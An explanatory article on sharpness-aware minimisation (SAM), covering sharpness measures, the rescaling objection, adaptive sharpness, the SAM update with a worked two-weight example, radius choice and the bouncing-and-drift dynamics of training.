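# Sharpness-aware minimisation: training for flat minima, with noisy labels and under differential privacy

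## Loss surfaces and what sharpness means

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a method of training neural networks, introduced in 2020. Ordinary training searches for weights that give the network small errors on the training examples. SAM searches for weights where the errors are small and stay small when the weights shift slightly in any direction. Researchers hope that such a network will do better on new data. They have since applied SAM to data with wrong labels and to training that protects the privacy of the people whose records it uses. "Sharpness" has several definitions, all of which require some background.

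### Training a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which can be written as a list w. The network takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and computes an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. Training requires a set of inputs with the right answers, called labels, and a loss L(w), which measures how far the outputs are from the labels, averaged over the training examples. Training changes w until L(w) is small.

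The smallest network worth drawing has two weights, x and y. It multiplies its input by x and then multiplies the result by y. Suppose there is one training example, with input 1 and label 1, and the loss is the square of the error:

L(x, y) = (xy − 1)²

*Hide & Seek* (Da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) illustrates its argument with a network of this form, and *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima* (Si and Yun, 2023) plots exactly this loss. When a network has only two weights, we can picture its loss as the height of the ground at each point on a map. The phrase "loss surface" comes from this picture, and people still use it for networks with millions of weights, whose loss can't be pictured this way.

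The gradient, ∇L(w), is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest ascent. Here it is (2y(xy − 1), 2x(xy − 1)). Gradient descent repeatedly steps the other way:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. At the point (1, 2), the loss is 1 and the gradient is (4, 2). With η = 0.1, one step leads to (0.6, 1.8), where the loss is 0.0064.

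Computing the full gradient on a real data set is slow because every training example contributes to it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore estimates the gradient at each step from a small random sample of the examples, called the batch. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) gave 32 to 512 examples as the usual range at the time. A smaller batch makes each step faster to compute but noisier. One pass through all the training data is called an epoch.

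The goal of training a network is generalisation, meaning good performance on new data. Researchers estimate it with a test set that they keep out of training. The generalisation gap is the difference between the loss on new data and the loss on the training data. A network with a low training error and a high test error has overfitted.

Training loss alone is a poor guide to how well a network generalises. Most networks in use are overparametrised, meaning that they have many more weights than training examples (*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, 2019). With more unknowns than conditions, the best settings tend to form curves and surfaces, as in the two-weight network, where the single example leaves a curve of perfect solutions, xy = 1. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports an experiment that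 replaced all the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. SGD with unchanged settings still drove the training loss of several networks to zero, although the labels had no relation to the images. The same networks do well on test data when the labels are real. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this contrast as a puzzle, because classical theory explains a small generalisation gap by the simplicity of the models, and models that can fit random labels are not simple.

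Keskar and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 twice, once with small batches and once with large ones. Both versions reached 99.99% accuracy on the training data, but on the test data the small-batch version scored 89.24% and the large-batch version 87.26%. Something other than the training loss explains this gap, and sharpness is a natural candidate, partly because one can compute it without test data.

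### Three measures of sharpness

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the shape of the surface there depends on second derivatives. The Hessian, H, is the matrix that holds them: the entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weights i and j. For a small move v away from a minimum,

L(w + v) ≈ L(w) + ½ vᵀHv

The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions on the surface, and each eigenvalue is the curvature in its direction. On the curve xy = 1 the Hessian of the two-weight loss has rows (2y², 2) and (2, 2x²). One eigenvalue is zero, for the direction along the curve, where the loss does not change. The other is 2(x² + y²), for the direction straight across the valley.

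Most of the literature uses one of three numbers. The first is worst-case sharpness, the largest rise in the loss within a ball of radius ρ around the weights:

max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) − L(w)

SAM's objective uses worst-case sharpness, the largest rise in loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Another measure of sharpness is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, λmax, which is the largest curvature in any direction. A third is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of all its eigenvalues, which takes every direction into account. Near a minimum and for small ρ, worst-case sharpness is about ½ρ²λmax. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ is added to each weight instead, the average rise in loss is about ½ρ² times the trace.

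| Minimum | Top eigenvalue | Trace | Largest rise within ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 0.021 |
| (2, 0.5) | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0.044 |
| (10, 0.1) | about 200 | about 200 | 1.00 |

The flattest minima are (1, 1) and its mirror image (−1, −1), and the valley narrows steadily towards either end of the curve. The top eigenvalue and the trace agree here only because the other eigenvalue is zero, and in a large network they can differ. Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around their large-batch solutions rose steeply only within a small subspace, about 5% of the whole, and was fairly flat in most other directions. A random move mostly misses the steep directions, which a worst-case search is designed to find.

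### Where the idea came from

The argument for flat minima goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994). Weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely than those at a sharp one, so they take fewer bits to describe, and by the minimum description length principle a simpler description should generalise better. Their algorithm favoured weights surrounded by a large box within which the error stayed tolerable. On a noisy two-class problem where the lowest achievable error was 9.27%, ten networks trained this way came within 0.25 percentage points of that limit, while ten ordinary ones were 1.10 to 1.37 points above it. The full account, *Flat Minima* (1997), is the version people usually cite. Two decades later, Keskar and colleagues revived the idea to explain why networks trained with large batches generalise worse. They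 measured the largest rise in the loss within a small box around the weights, as a percentage of one plus the loss. For the CIFAR-10 network that reached equal training accuracy with both batch sizes, this was about 9% after small-batch training and 925% after large-batch training. Across six networks, the difference was one to two orders of magnitude. They proposed that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp minima. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) instead attributed the generalisation gap to the smaller number of updates in large-batch training, and, as the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports, extra updates could close it completely.

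### The rescaling objection

A more basic problem, raised in 2017, is that the top eigenvalue can change even when the network's function does not. The two-weight network shows this. It multiplies its input by 1 at (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1), so its test error is the same at all three points. Yet the top eigenvalue rises from 4 at (1, 1) to 200 at (10, 0.1), and at (100, 0.01) it would be about 20,000.

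Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the same rescaling is possible in real networks. Many networks pass the output of each layer through a rectifier (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying a rectifier's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. So multiplying all the weights in one layer by α and dividing those in the next layer by α leaves the function unchanged. The Hessian H becomes DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for each weight in the first layer and α for each weight in the second. In the example, every entry of H at (1, 1) is 2. With α = 2, DHD has rows (0.5, 2) and (2, 8), and its top eigenvalue is 8.5, as in the table. From any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, a suitable α gives an equivalent minimum with an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue and trace.

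Worst-case sharpness in a ball has the same problem. Dinh and colleagues shrink one layer until its overall length is no more than the radius of the ball. The ball then contains a point where that whole layer is zero, so the network gives the same output for every input. For example, at (10, 0.1) with ρ = 0.1, subtracting 0.1 from y makes it zero, and the loss rises to 1.

Volume fails as a measure of flatness for a different reason. It is measured over the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays below some tolerance c. In the example, this region is a strip along the curve, with height 2√c/x at each positive x, and its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume is also infinite for rectifier networks with one hidden layer, so every minimum is equally flat by this measure. In the example, rescaling preserves the area of the kind of box that Hochreiter and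 Schmidhuber actually computed, because it stretches the box in one direction and shrinks it by the same factor in the other, but the box's volume does change when the two layers have different numbers of weights.

The rescaling argument rules out any simple law that flat minima generalise and sharp ones do not. It leaves open whether training ever reaches such lopsided settings, since Dinh and colleagues constructed their rescaled networks rather than finding them with SGD. They accept that, among the minima that standard algorithms find, the ones that generalise well tend to be flatter, but they ask that any claim about flatness specify the parametrisation. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that some of the flat directions on a loss surface come from the way the weights represent the function and carry no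 information about the function itself. It also lists a second way for different weights to give the same function, which is to reorder the hidden units of a layer. Reordering does not affect sharpness measured by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, because it permutes the matrix's rows and columns and leaves those eigenvalues unchanged.

One reply is to stop judging sharpness in isolation. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) works with a bound on test error that contains both sharpness and the size of the weights. Simple rescalings that lower one often raise the other, so the combination is harder to manipulate than sharpness by itself. (In the two-weight example the two rise together, because the top eigenvalue is exactly twice the squared length of the weight vector, and the combination simply picks out (1, 1) and its mirror image.)

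### Adaptive sharpness

The more common reply changes the ball. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, measure each move relative to the size of the weight that moves. Their adaptive sharpness is

max over ‖T⁻¹v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) − L(w), with T = diag(|w₁|, …, |wₖ|)

The ball becomes an ellipsoid that extends ρ|wᵢ| from its centre along the axis of weight i. With ρ = 0.1, a weight of 10 may move by up to 1 and a weight of 0.1 by up to 0.01.

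In the example, let the move be v = (ax, by), so that a and b are the fractional changes in the two weights. The condition becomes a² + b² ≤ ρ². Since xy = 1, the loss after the move is ((1 + a)(1 + b) − 1)². This doesn't depend on x or y, so all the minima on the curve have the same adaptive sharpness, 0.021 at ρ = 0.1. Kwon and colleagues prove that adaptive sharpness stays the same under any rescaling of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged. They also give a version that uses one scale for all the weights in a convolution filter (a small block of weights that an image network slides across the picture). Across models trained with various batch sizes, learning rates and other settings, the rank correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.636 for adaptive sharpness and 0.174 for ordinary sharpness. ASAM is SAM with the ellipsoid in place of the ball.

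Adaptive sharpness corrects for rescaling and little else. Even that correction is approximate in practice, because implementations add a small constant to each |wᵢ| so that weights of exactly zero can move. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Ueno, Hayashi and Kato, 2026) uses 0.01. With that constant, the curvature measured by adaptive sharpness in the example is 4.08 at (1, 1) and 4.42 at (10, 0.1), where the exact formula gives 4 at both. The difference is small compared with the gap between 4 and 200 under ordinary sharpness. Biases, which a layer adds instead of multiplying by, need separate treatment because shifting them can also change sharpness. Kwon and colleagues derive that the entries for biases in T must be constants.

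Classifiers pose a different problem because they usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling towards zero as the correct class's score rises further above the others. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its last layer by ten lowers the loss without changing any of its decisions. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that this also lowers the adaptive sharpness. Normalising the scores before computing the loss removes the effect.

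Transformers, the architecture behind language models, have a larger set of weight settings that compute the same function. Their attention layers use two weight matrices only through their product, so inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the two leaves the product unchanged. Scaling weights one at a time produces only a small part of this set. Da Silva and colleagues therefore treat all equivalent settings as a single point and measure distances between those points along curved paths. To a first approximation, their measure reduces to existing forms of adaptive sharpness, and they report that its higher-order terms recover a correlation with generalisation in transformers.

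Dinh and colleagues also raised a broader objection that no rescaling scheme answers. Replacing the weights with a suitable invertible function of them, which may be nonlinear, can make a chosen minimum flatter or sharper. Jacobsen and Arvanitidis (2025) address this in *Monge SAM* with a version of SAM that derives its measure of distance from the loss surface, which makes it invariant under all such changes.

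Invariance is necessary for a good sharpness measure but not sufficient. Many measures are invariant, and *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) notes that they differ in how closely they follow generalisation. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with three optimisers (rules for turning gradients into updates). At a fixed learning rate, solutions from the optimiser Muon had an average adaptive sharpness of 0.82, against 2.06 for SGD, but their generalisation gap was not comparably smaller. They conclude that adaptive sharpness still depends somewhat on parametrisation. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger modern networks and found that its link with test error was weak and sometimes negative.

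## The worst-case perturbation step and how it is computed

SAM makes worst-case sharpness part of what training minimises. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, set out to find weights that solve

min over w of { max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) } + λ‖w‖²

The perturbation v shifts all the weights at once, and the perturbation radius ρ caps its length. The inner maximum is therefore the highest loss within distance ρ of w. The last term is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, whose strength λ the user chooses.

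Adding and subtracting L(w) splits the inner maximum in two:

max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) = L(w) + [max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) − L(w)]

The bracketed term is the worst-case sharpness from the previous section, so the SAM objective can fall even when the loss rises slightly, provided the sharpness falls by more. In the two-weight network, the loss is zero along the curve xy = 1, so without weight decay the objective there equals the sharpness. Along this curve, it is lowest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

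### The bound behind the objective

Foret and colleagues motivate this objective with a bound on L_D(w), the average loss on new data from the same source as the training set. For any ρ, with high probability over the choice of training examples,

L_D(w) ≤ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) + h(‖w‖²/ρ²)

where h is an increasing function. For a network with k weights and n training examples, and a probability of at least 99%, the second term is

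√( [k log(1 + (‖w‖²/ρ²)(1 + √(log n / k))²) + 4 log(100n) + Õ(1)] / (n − 1) )

where Õ(1) stands for terms that grow at most logarithmically. The ratio ‖w‖²/ρ² compares the size of the weights with the precision they need, which brings the bound close to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument from description length. Raising ρ shrinks this second term but enlarges the first, because the maximum then covers a bigger ball.

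The theorem also assumes that adding Gaussian noise to the weights does not lower the average loss on new data. Foret and colleagues expect this to hold at the end of training, though not for arbitrary weights.

The bound is useless as a numerical guarantee for large networks. If the loss cannot exceed 1, the bound is trivial whenever ‖w‖² > ρ²(exp(4n/k) − 1). With 50,000 examples, 10 million weights and ρ = 0.05, this holds for any weight vector longer than about 0.007. Foret and colleagues use the bound only to guide the form of the objective, and they replace h with the weight decay term because the exact shape of h depends on details of the proof. The proof works with random perturbations and brings in the maximum only at the end. This is one reason Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, doubt that the bound explains SAM's gains.

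### From the objective to an update

Finding the true worst point in a ball with millions of dimensions would cost far too much to do at every step. Foret and colleagues instead approximate the loss near w by a straight slope, the first-order Taylor expansion. Writing g for the gradient ∇L(w),

L(w + v) ≈ L(w) + vᵀg

Only vᵀg depends on v. Its largest possible value is ‖v‖‖g‖, which it reaches when v points the same way as g. The best v of length at most ρ is therefore

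v̂ = ρ g/‖g‖

and the predicted rise in the loss is ρ‖g‖. In words, the approximate worst point lies a distance ρ straight uphill.

The same argument works for other measures of length. If the p-norm of v has to stay below ρ, the solution is

v̂ = ρ sign(g) |g|^(q−1) / (‖g‖_q^q)^(1/p), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

where the sign, absolute value and power apply to each weight separately. Setting p = 2 gives back the normalised gradient. With p = ∞, every weight moves by ρ in whichever direction raises the loss, and with p = 1 only the weight with the steepest slope moves. Foret and colleagues compared p = 2 and p = ∞ on CIFAR-10 and got better accuracy with p = 2. Both did better than random perturbations of a fixed length.

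The next task is to differentiate L(w + v̂) with respect to w. Since v̂ itself depends on w, the chain rule gives two terms:

∇[L(w + v̂(w))] = ∇L(w + v̂) + (dv̂/dw)ᵀ ∇L(w + v̂)

The second term contains the Hessian, because v̂ depends on the gradient and the Hessian is the gradient's derivative. Standard software can compute it without ever building the full matrix, but at extra cost. Foret and colleagues drop it, which leaves

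∇[L(w + v̂(w))] ≈ ∇L(w + v̂)

Dropping the term is less crude than it looks, because the term would be zero if v̂ were the exact worst point on the surface of the ball. The gradient there would point straight out from the centre, while v̂, whose length is fixed, can only move at right angles to that direction. The term is therefore nonzero only because of the error in v̂. It carries a factor of ρ/‖g‖, so it can grow near a minimum, where the gradient is small.

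Foret and colleagues tested the shortcut by training a network on CIFAR-10 with and without the Hessian term. The two updates pointed in almost the same direction during the first half of training and differed more as the network neared convergence. The version with the term ended with higher test error, for reasons they call unclear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that solving the inner maximisation more accurately makes the same ρ effectively too large. That explanation applies better to a more accurate search for the worst point than to the Hessian term, which changes the derivative but not the perturbation.

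Searching more thoroughly for the worst-case perturbation makes little difference to test error. When Foret and colleagues replaced the single uphill step with five, the error stayed at 2.77% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 16.72% to 16.60% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried ten steps on CIFAR-10, which mainly lowered the best ρ from 0.1 to 0.05.

It may still seem odd to compute a gradient at one point and apply it at another. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, point out that a gradient from a distant point would carry almost no information about the surface around w. Their explanation is that the gradient at w + v̂, used as a direction from w, points closer to the worst point in the neighbourhood than g does. A step the opposite way is then a more direct retreat from it. They plot this for a network in training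 on CIFAR-100, and prove a version for a loss that is quadratic near w and curves upwards in every direction. In their proof, the loss is higher along the shifted gradient than along g once the distance is large enough. (At very short distances g is by definition the steepest direction.)

Plots in the XSAM paper also show that SAM's estimate of the direction towards the highest nearby loss is often poor, and that its accuracy varies during training. Taking several uphill steps can make the estimate worse, because the final gradient may come from a point far from the original line. XSAM instead measures the loss in several directions within a plane and moves the weights away from the direction where it is highest. It repeats this search only occasionally, so 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 took 2.39 hours, against 2.35 for SAM with the same network. XSAM was also more accurate than SAM in the paper's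 experiments.

### The algorithm and one step by hand

The resulting algorithm adds two lines to SGD. L_B denotes the loss on the current batch.

| | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw a batch B | Draw a batch B |
| 2 | g = ∇L_B(w) | g = ∇L_B(w) |
| 3 | | v = ρ g/‖g‖ |
| 4 | | g′ = ∇L_B(w + v) |
| 5 | w ← w − ηg | w ← w − ηg′ |

After the ascent step in line 3, SAM returns to w before taking the descent step in line 5, and the finished network runs with unperturbed weights. Both gradients use the same batch, and computing the second roughly doubles the computation per step. Any other optimiser can replace SGD in line 5.

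The algorithm also departs from the objective by computing a new perturbation for each batch, or for each part of a batch when several processors share the work, instead of a single one for all n training examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion call the single-perturbation version n-SAM and the other m-SAM, where m is the number of examples that share a perturbation. With all these changes, it is not obvious what the algorithm minimises. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) prove in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* that it penalises a different kind of sharpness from the one in the objective.

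The two-weight loss (xy − 1)² illustrates the perturbation step. At the point (2, 0.6), the network's output is 1.2 instead of 1, so the loss is 0.04. The gradient is (0.24, 0.80), with length 0.835. Rescaling it to length ρ = 0.1 gives the perturbation v = (0.029, 0.096), so SAM takes its second gradient at (2.029, 0.696), where the loss is 0.169. The maximum loss within the ball of radius ρ is 0.170, so the straight-line approximation is nearly exact here.

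| | Plain step | SAM step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient taken at | (2, 0.6) | (2.029, 0.696) |
| Gradient | (0.240, 0.800) | (0.573, 1.670) |
| New weights | (1.988, 0.560) | (1.971, 0.517) |
| New loss | 0.0128 | 0.0003 |

SAM's step differs from the plain step mainly in length. The ascent point is higher up the valley wall, where the slope is steeper, so SAM's gradient is about 2.1 times as long as the plain gradient. The longer step accounts for the lower loss, and a plain step with a learning rate of 0.106 would have reached a loss just as low.

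The SAM step also differs from the plain step in direction. The gradient of this loss is 2(xy − 1) times (y, x). The ascent step raises y by 16% and x by only 1.4%, so a larger share of the descent goes into lowering x. The plain step lowers x by 0.30 for each unit it lowers y, while the SAM step lowers x by 0.34. The direction from (2, 0.6) to the true worst point also has a ratio of 0.34, as Chen and Zhou's account predicts. Lowering x, the larger weight, moves the network along the valley towards the valley's flattest point, (1, 1).

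The quantity x² − y² measures progress in that direction. It is zero at (1, 1), and very small plain steps leave it unchanged. It starts at 3.640 and falls to 3.639 after the plain step, 3.633 after the plain step with the larger learning rate, and 3.619 after the SAM step. The effect of one step is small, but training takes many thousands of steps. The Hessian term that SAM drops would have changed the SAM gradient by only (−0.001, 0.003).

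### Two near-identical methods

Two other groups arrived at almost the same step in 2020. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* appeared in April, six months before SAM. It concerns adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images that have been altered slightly to make it misclassify them. Networks trained this way overfit badly. One reached 84% accuracy on altered training images but 43% on altered test images. The method perturbs the weights as well as the images, takes the gradient at the perturbed weights, and then subtracts the weight perturbation, as SAM does. It limits each layer's perturbation to a fixed fraction of the length of that layer's weight vector, partly because of the rescaling problem. SAM uses a single ρ for the whole network, which doesn't protect against that problem.

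Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2020), in *Regularizing Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Perturbation*, start from the same worst-case loss as Foret and colleagues, whose work they describe as concurrent and independent. Zheng and colleagues multiply the gradient by a fixed number and shorten the result only if it is longer than ρ, so their perturbation can shrink near a minimum, whereas SAM's always has length ρ. They prove that, for a small enough ascent, the update is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the gradient's length. On CIFAR-10, their method cut one network's test error from 5.02% to 3.97%, while random perturbations cut it only to 4.97%.

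Fixing the perturbation's length seems to matter little. Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed the division by ‖g‖ from SAM and got test errors of 4.15% on CIFAR-10 and 19.30% on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.94% and 19.22% when they kept it. These differences are within the variation between runs. The best setting changed from a radius of 0.2 to a multiplier of 0.3, so anyone who removes the division has to tune again.

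### Choosing the radius

SAM adds one setting, the radius ρ, to those of the underlying optimiser. Foret and colleagues compared values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on a held-out 10% of the training data. The best value was usually 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.05 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100. They recommend 0.05 as a default. With that value and no further tuning, SAM had a lower test error than SGD in all 15 combinations of network and data augmentation they tried on each data set.

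As ρ shrinks to zero, the objective becomes the ordinary loss and the benefit disappears. Zheng and colleagues model each minimum as an upside-down bell curve and show that, when ρ is large, the objective can be lower at a minimum that is barely flatter than another but has a much higher loss. The network then underfits, meaning that it does badly even on the training data. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the training loss rose when ρ was large, and the test loss was lowest when ρ was about 0.06.

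The clearest example of both failures comes from Foret and colleagues' experiments with wrong labels. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised, then retrained on the labels that the first network predicted, and measured errors on correctly labelled images. (Their table calls the figures accuracies, but they fit the rest of the results only as error rates.)

| ρ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
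|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with 40% label noise | 31.2% | 28.7% | 25.6% | 6.0% | 7.4% | 40.9% |

The default of 0.05 gives little of the gain here, and 0.5 is worse than no perturbation. With 80% of the labels randomised, the best value was 0.05, which gave 21.0%, while 0.1 gave 56.1%.

Later work suggests that choosing ρ involves a trade-off. *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) reports training runs on CIFAR-100 with 18 values of ρ. A larger ρ went with a smaller top Hessian eigenvalue for nearly every learning rate and batch size, as long as training remained stable. However, *Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) shows that with a constant ρ, the convergence guarantee stops once the gradient's length has fallen to βρ, where the smoothness constant β is the most that the gradient can change per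 unit of distance. A larger ρ raises this threshold and so weakens the guarantee.

### Fixing the loss instead of the radius

A constant ρ also means that the predicted rise in the loss, ρ‖g‖, changes whenever the gradient does. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, propose to reverse this. Their method, LE-SAM (for "loss-equated"), fixes the predicted rise at a budget s and works out the radius from it:

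ρₜ = s/‖g‖

The rest of the algorithm is the same as in SAM. At (2, 0.6) in the two-weight example, a budget of 0.0835 gives the same radius as before, 0.1. After the SAM step to (1.971, 0.517), the gradient's length is only 0.074 and the radius jumps to 1.1, more than twice the value of y. In some runs, Wang and colleagues therefore cap the radius and use a schedule that reduces the budget to zero towards the end of training.

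Their reason for the change starts from a more accurate expansion of the loss at the ascent point:

L(w + v̂) ≈ L(w) + ρ‖g‖ + ½ v̂ᵀHv̂

The last term concerns flatness, but the middle term is larger for most of training. LE-SAM still penalises the length of the gradient, through its logarithm, even though it holds the middle term constant at s. Wang and colleagues conclude that only curvature is left to minimise, because a constant has no gradient, but this does not follow from the update they use. Like SAM, LE-SAM treats the perturbation v as fixed when differentiating, so the update is approximately g + Hv. This is the gradient of L(w) + ρ‖g‖ for SAM and of L(w) + s log‖g‖ for LE-SAM.

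The accuracy gains don't depend on that argument. On CIFAR-100, replacing SAM with LE-SAM raised test accuracy from 80.17% to 81.51%, from 83.42% to 84.91% and from 84.46% to 85.91% on three networks. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, the gains were 0.71 and 0.77 percentage points on two networks, and on CIFAR-10 they were between 0.08 and 0.33 points. An epoch took at most 3% longer than with SAM. LE-SAM still requires choosing a budget, although accuracy on CIFAR-100 changed little for budgets between 0.3 and 0.5.

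Rossi, Campelo and Oliveira (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, also object to a fixed radius ρ, arguing that it can be too small to escape a sharp region and too large to settle in a flat one. Near a minimum, the gradient of a batch is also mostly sampling noise, so a full-length perturbation goes in an almost random direction. Their method, CAP-SAM, multiplies the radius by a constant factor when the estimated sharpness has risen since the last step and divides it by the same factor when the sharpness has fallen. The estimate is roughly proportional to the length of the gradient, so the radius tends to shrink as the gradient does, whereas LE-SAM's grows.

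CAP-SAM also improved on fixed radii. Across four networks and four variants of SAM, the average gain was 0.23 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.14 on CIFAR-100. For standard SAM on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 77.45% to 77.65%. The two rules respond to a shrinking gradient in opposite ways, so their gains can't both come from having found the right response. Both add settings that a fixed radius doesn't have, and some of the improvement may come from the extra tuning. Comparing the two rules on the same networks, with equal effort spent tuning each rule and the fixed radius, would help identify the source of the gains.

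## What the approximate step minimises and where it stops

SAM's objective is to find weights with a low worst-case loss. The algorithm replaces the worst point with a point in the direction of the gradient, and ignores how that point moves when the weights change. Either approximation could change which minimum training reaches. Wen and colleagues analysed the two separately and together, and found that each alone suggests the wrong minimum, but that the two errors cancel when every step uses the full data set.

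### Three sharpness-aware losses

Wen and colleagues separate three losses that are easy to confuse. Subtracting L(w) from each gives a measure of sharpness.

| Loss | Definition | Sharpness at a minimum, for small ρ | Minimum it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-direction | max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) | ½ρ²λmax | Smallest top eigenvalue |
| Ascent-direction | L(w + ρg/‖g‖) | ½ρ²λmin | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue as low as possible |
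| Average-direction | Average of L(w + ρu) over random directions u of length 1 | ρ²/(2k) × trace | Smallest trace |

Here k is the number of weights and λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian that isn't zero.

The surprising entry is the one for the ascent-direction loss, which SAM's uphill step computes. Near a minimum, this loss exceeds L(w) by ρ‖g‖ plus a curvature term, ½ρ² gᵀHg/‖g‖², in which gᵀHg/‖g‖² is the curvature in the direction of the gradient. Very close to a minimum, ‖g‖ is negligible but the gradient still has a direction, and the loss is lowest where that direction has the least curvature. Completely flat directions are excluded because the loss doesn't change along them, so the gradient has almost no component there. The lowest curvature available is therefore the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of H. Minimising this loss would require low curvature in only one of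 the remaining directions, however steep the others were.

The average-direction loss is most closely linked to the bound behind SAM, because the proof uses random perturbations. That theory alone gives a stronger case for penalising the trace than for penalising the top eigenvalue.

The two-weight network can't tell the three losses apart, because its Hessian has only one non-zero eigenvalue at a minimum. Wen and colleagues use an example with four weights:

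L(w) = F₁(w₁, w₂) w₃² + F₂(w₁, w₂) w₄², with F₁ > F₂ > 0

The loss is zero whenever w₃ and w₄ are zero, so w₁ and w₂ give a position on a flat valley floor. The walls rise in two directions, and their curvatures, 2F₁ and 2F₂, depend on the position. Wen and colleagues ran three algorithms on this loss with small learning rates. All of them soon reached the floor and then crept along it to different places:

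- Full-batch SAM went to the point with the smallest F₁, the top eigenvalue.
- Gradient descent on the ascent-direction loss, with the Hessian term that SAM drops, went to the point with the smallest F₂.
- SAM with a batch size of one, treating the two terms of the loss as two training examples, went to the point with the smallest F₁ + F₂.

So dropping the Hessian term saves time and also changes which minimum training reaches. This may be why Foret and colleagues got a higher test error when they kept the term, a result they could not explain.

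### Bouncing across the valley

To see why full-batch SAM picks out the top eigenvalue, it helps to begin with a plain quadratic bowl, the case that Bartlett, Long and Bousquet (2022), in *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, solve in full. Measure the weights from the bottom of the bowl, along the eigenvectors of the Hessian. One SAM step multiplies the component along eigenvector i by

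1 − ηλᵢ − ηρλᵢ²/‖g‖

Far from the minimum, ‖g‖ is large, so the last term hardly matters and SAM behaves like gradient descent. As the gradient shrinks, the last term grows until the factor turns negative. The weights then land on the other side of the valley.

A component keeps its size when its factor is exactly −1. For the steepest direction this happens when ‖g‖ = ηρλ₁²/(2 − ηλ₁), where λ₁ is the top eigenvalue. At that gradient length the factors for all gentler directions lie strictly between −1 and 1, so those components die away. What remains is a steady bounce along the top eigenvector, at a distance from the bottom of

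ηρλ₁/(2 − ηλ₁)

Bartlett and colleagues illustrate this with eigenvalues 1 and ½, η = 0.2 and ρ = 1. The bounce settles at 0.111 on either side of the minimum, after which each step multiplies the component in the gentler direction by 0.45. They prove that the bounce develops from almost every random starting point if η is below 1/(2λ₁) and the top eigenvalue is strictly larger than the next. The worst-case loss of a quadratic bowl is lowest at the bottom, so the bounce does not minimise the objective.

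Ordinary gradient descent can bounce in the same way, but only when the learning rate is close to 2/λ₁. SAM bounces at learning rates far below that.

### The drift to flatter ground

In a quadratic bowl the curvature is the same everywhere and the bounce is the end of the story. In the four-weight example the curvature changes along the floor. Suppose SAM is bouncing in w₃, the steeper direction, with w₄ near zero. The gradient points along w₃, so the ascent step carries the weights a further distance ρ up the wall. The slope with respect to w₁ at that higher point is

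(∂F₁/∂w₁)(|w₃| + ρ)² ≈ ρ² ∂F₁/∂w₁

because the bounce is much smaller than ρ when η is small. The descent step therefore changes w₁ by −ηρ² ∂F₁/∂w₁. The sign is the same on both sides of the valley, so the bounces cancel over time and the small sideways moves add up. They carry the weights towards lower F₁. The other curvature, F₂, has no influence because w₄ is close to zero. Gradient descent takes its slopes near the floor, where w₃² is tiny, and gets almost no sideways push.

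For a general loss, the drift per step is −½ηρ² times the gradient of the Hessian's top eigenvalue, restricted to directions along the set of minima. Bartlett and colleagues point out that SAM therefore gets information about a third derivative of the loss from two ordinary gradients.

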